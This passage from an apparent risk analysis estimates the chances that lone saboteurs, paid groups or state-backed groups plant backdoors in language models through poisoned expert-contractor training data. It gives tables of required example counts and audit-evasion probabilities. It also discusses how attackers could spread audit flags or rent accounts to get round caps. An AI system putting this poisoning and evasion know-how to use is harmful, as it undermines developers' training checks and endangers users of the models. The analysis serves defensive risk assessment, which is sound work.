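A sponsor who offers bribes to strangers risks being reported. If 0.5% of contributors would accept a bribe, the sponsor would have to approach about 2,000 to find ten. If only 1% of those who refused told the vendor, the vendor would receive about 20 reports. A sponsor would do better to use people who already trust one another, or to get its own people hired. The journal rings show that professionals can form such groups, but members of those rings could benefit by exchanging favourable reviews. Members of a poisoning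 group would gain little unless the sponsor paid them or they shared a cause.

### Three scenarios

The chance of a successful attack in a given year is the chance that somebody attempts one, multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. The second of these is itself the product of three chances:

- the attackers deliver enough poisoned examples to the same model;
- the checks miss the pattern;
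- the model learns the behaviour and keeps it through later training.

An attempt here means a serious effort to plant a backdoor, so it excludes the contributor who sometimes chose the worst answer. The table is for a vendor the size of Mercor.

| | Lone saboteur | Paid group of ten | State-backed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples wanted | 250 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Enough reach one model | 5–30% | 30–80% | 60–95% |
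| Checks miss the pattern | 36–86% | 43–93% | 20–97% |
| Model learns and keeps the behaviour | 10–50% | 10–50% | 20–70% |
| An attempt succeeds | 0.2–13% | 1–37% | 2–65% |
| Somebody attempts it in a year | 1–50% | 0.1–3% | 0.5–15% |
| Successful attack in a year | 0.002–6% | 0.001–1% | 0.01–10% |

Only the row on checks follows from the audit calculation. It assumes that an attack survives unless auditors flag at least two poisoned examples and the vendor connects them. Auditors flag at least two of the paid group's examples 71% of the time. If the vendor connects them 80% of the time, the attack survives with probability 1 − 0.71 × 0.80, or 43%. If the vendor connects them only 10% of the time, the probability is 93%. The lone saboteur's range assumes that the vendor connects the flags 20% to 90% of the time, because flags under one name are easier to connect. A state-backed group plants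 more examples and so risks more flags, but it may write errors that auditors spot only 2% of the time.

The lone saboteur's attempt rate comes from the journal figure and the two guessed discounts. The other attempt rates and the rows on delivery and learning are assumptions. A lone saboteur would rarely get 750 hours of work on one subject for one model. A state could pay people for as long as the attack took, place them with several vendors and rehearse the attack on open models. Even for a state, the chance of the model learning the behaviour is well below 100%, because later training often removes a backdoor.

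The ends of each range combine every favourable guess or every unfavourable one, so the truth is unlikely to be close to either. The estimate is more reliable for ranking the three scenarios once an attempt is under way. Ten people have a much better chance than one, because they can produce enough examples before a project ends and spread the flags among themselves.

State-backed attacks are hard to rule out. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that leading developers have acknowledged they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with foreign intelligence services. They were referring to employees and contractors with privileged access to internal models. A state with such an insider could steal a model or alter its training directly, and it could also put poisoned documents on the public web without hiring anyone. It might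 therefore never target data vendors, which is why the attempt rate in the table is only 0.5% to 15%.

### Which input matters most

Halving any of the four chances halves the final result, so their effects on the estimate differ only because some are more uncertain than others. The next table starts from middle values for the paid group: a 0.5% chance of an attempt, 50% for delivery, 70% for getting past the checks and 25% for learning. With these values, an attempt succeeds 8.75% of the time, and the chance of a successful attack in a year is about 0.04%. Each row changes one input and keeps the others fixed.

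| Input | Range | Attempt succeeds | Successful attack in a year | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody attempts it | 0.1–3% | 8.75% | 0.009–0.26% | 30 |
| Model learns and keeps the behaviour | 10–50% | 3.5–17.5% | 0.018–0.088% | 5 |
| Enough examples reach one model | 30–80% | 5.3–14% | 0.026–0.07% | 2.7 |
| Checks miss the pattern | 43–93% | 5.4–11.6% | 0.027–0.058% | 2.2 |

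The estimate depends most on the attempt rate, which also has the least evidence behind it. Better records could deter some attackers, but a vendor can't measure how many. Once somebody tries, the main uncertainty is whether the model keeps the behaviour. A developer could reduce that uncertainty by putting realistic professional errors through its own full training process and testing whether they persist.

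The vendor has more control over delivery. It could cap each expert at five examples, so that ten people could contribute only 50. On existing evidence, that is far too few for a precise backdoor, but it might be enough for a crude one. The cap would also be expensive, since a dataset of 10,000 examples would need 2,000 experts, and anyone who rented extra accounts could get around it.

Connecting flags costs less because the vendor has already paid reviewers to find the faults, so no extra reading of the original examples is needed. If the vendor compared the reasons for ordinary rejections as well as the audit flags, the 60 or so rejected examples would almost always include at least two it could connect. If it then connected them 80% of the time, the paid group would get past the checks 20% of the time instead of 43%.
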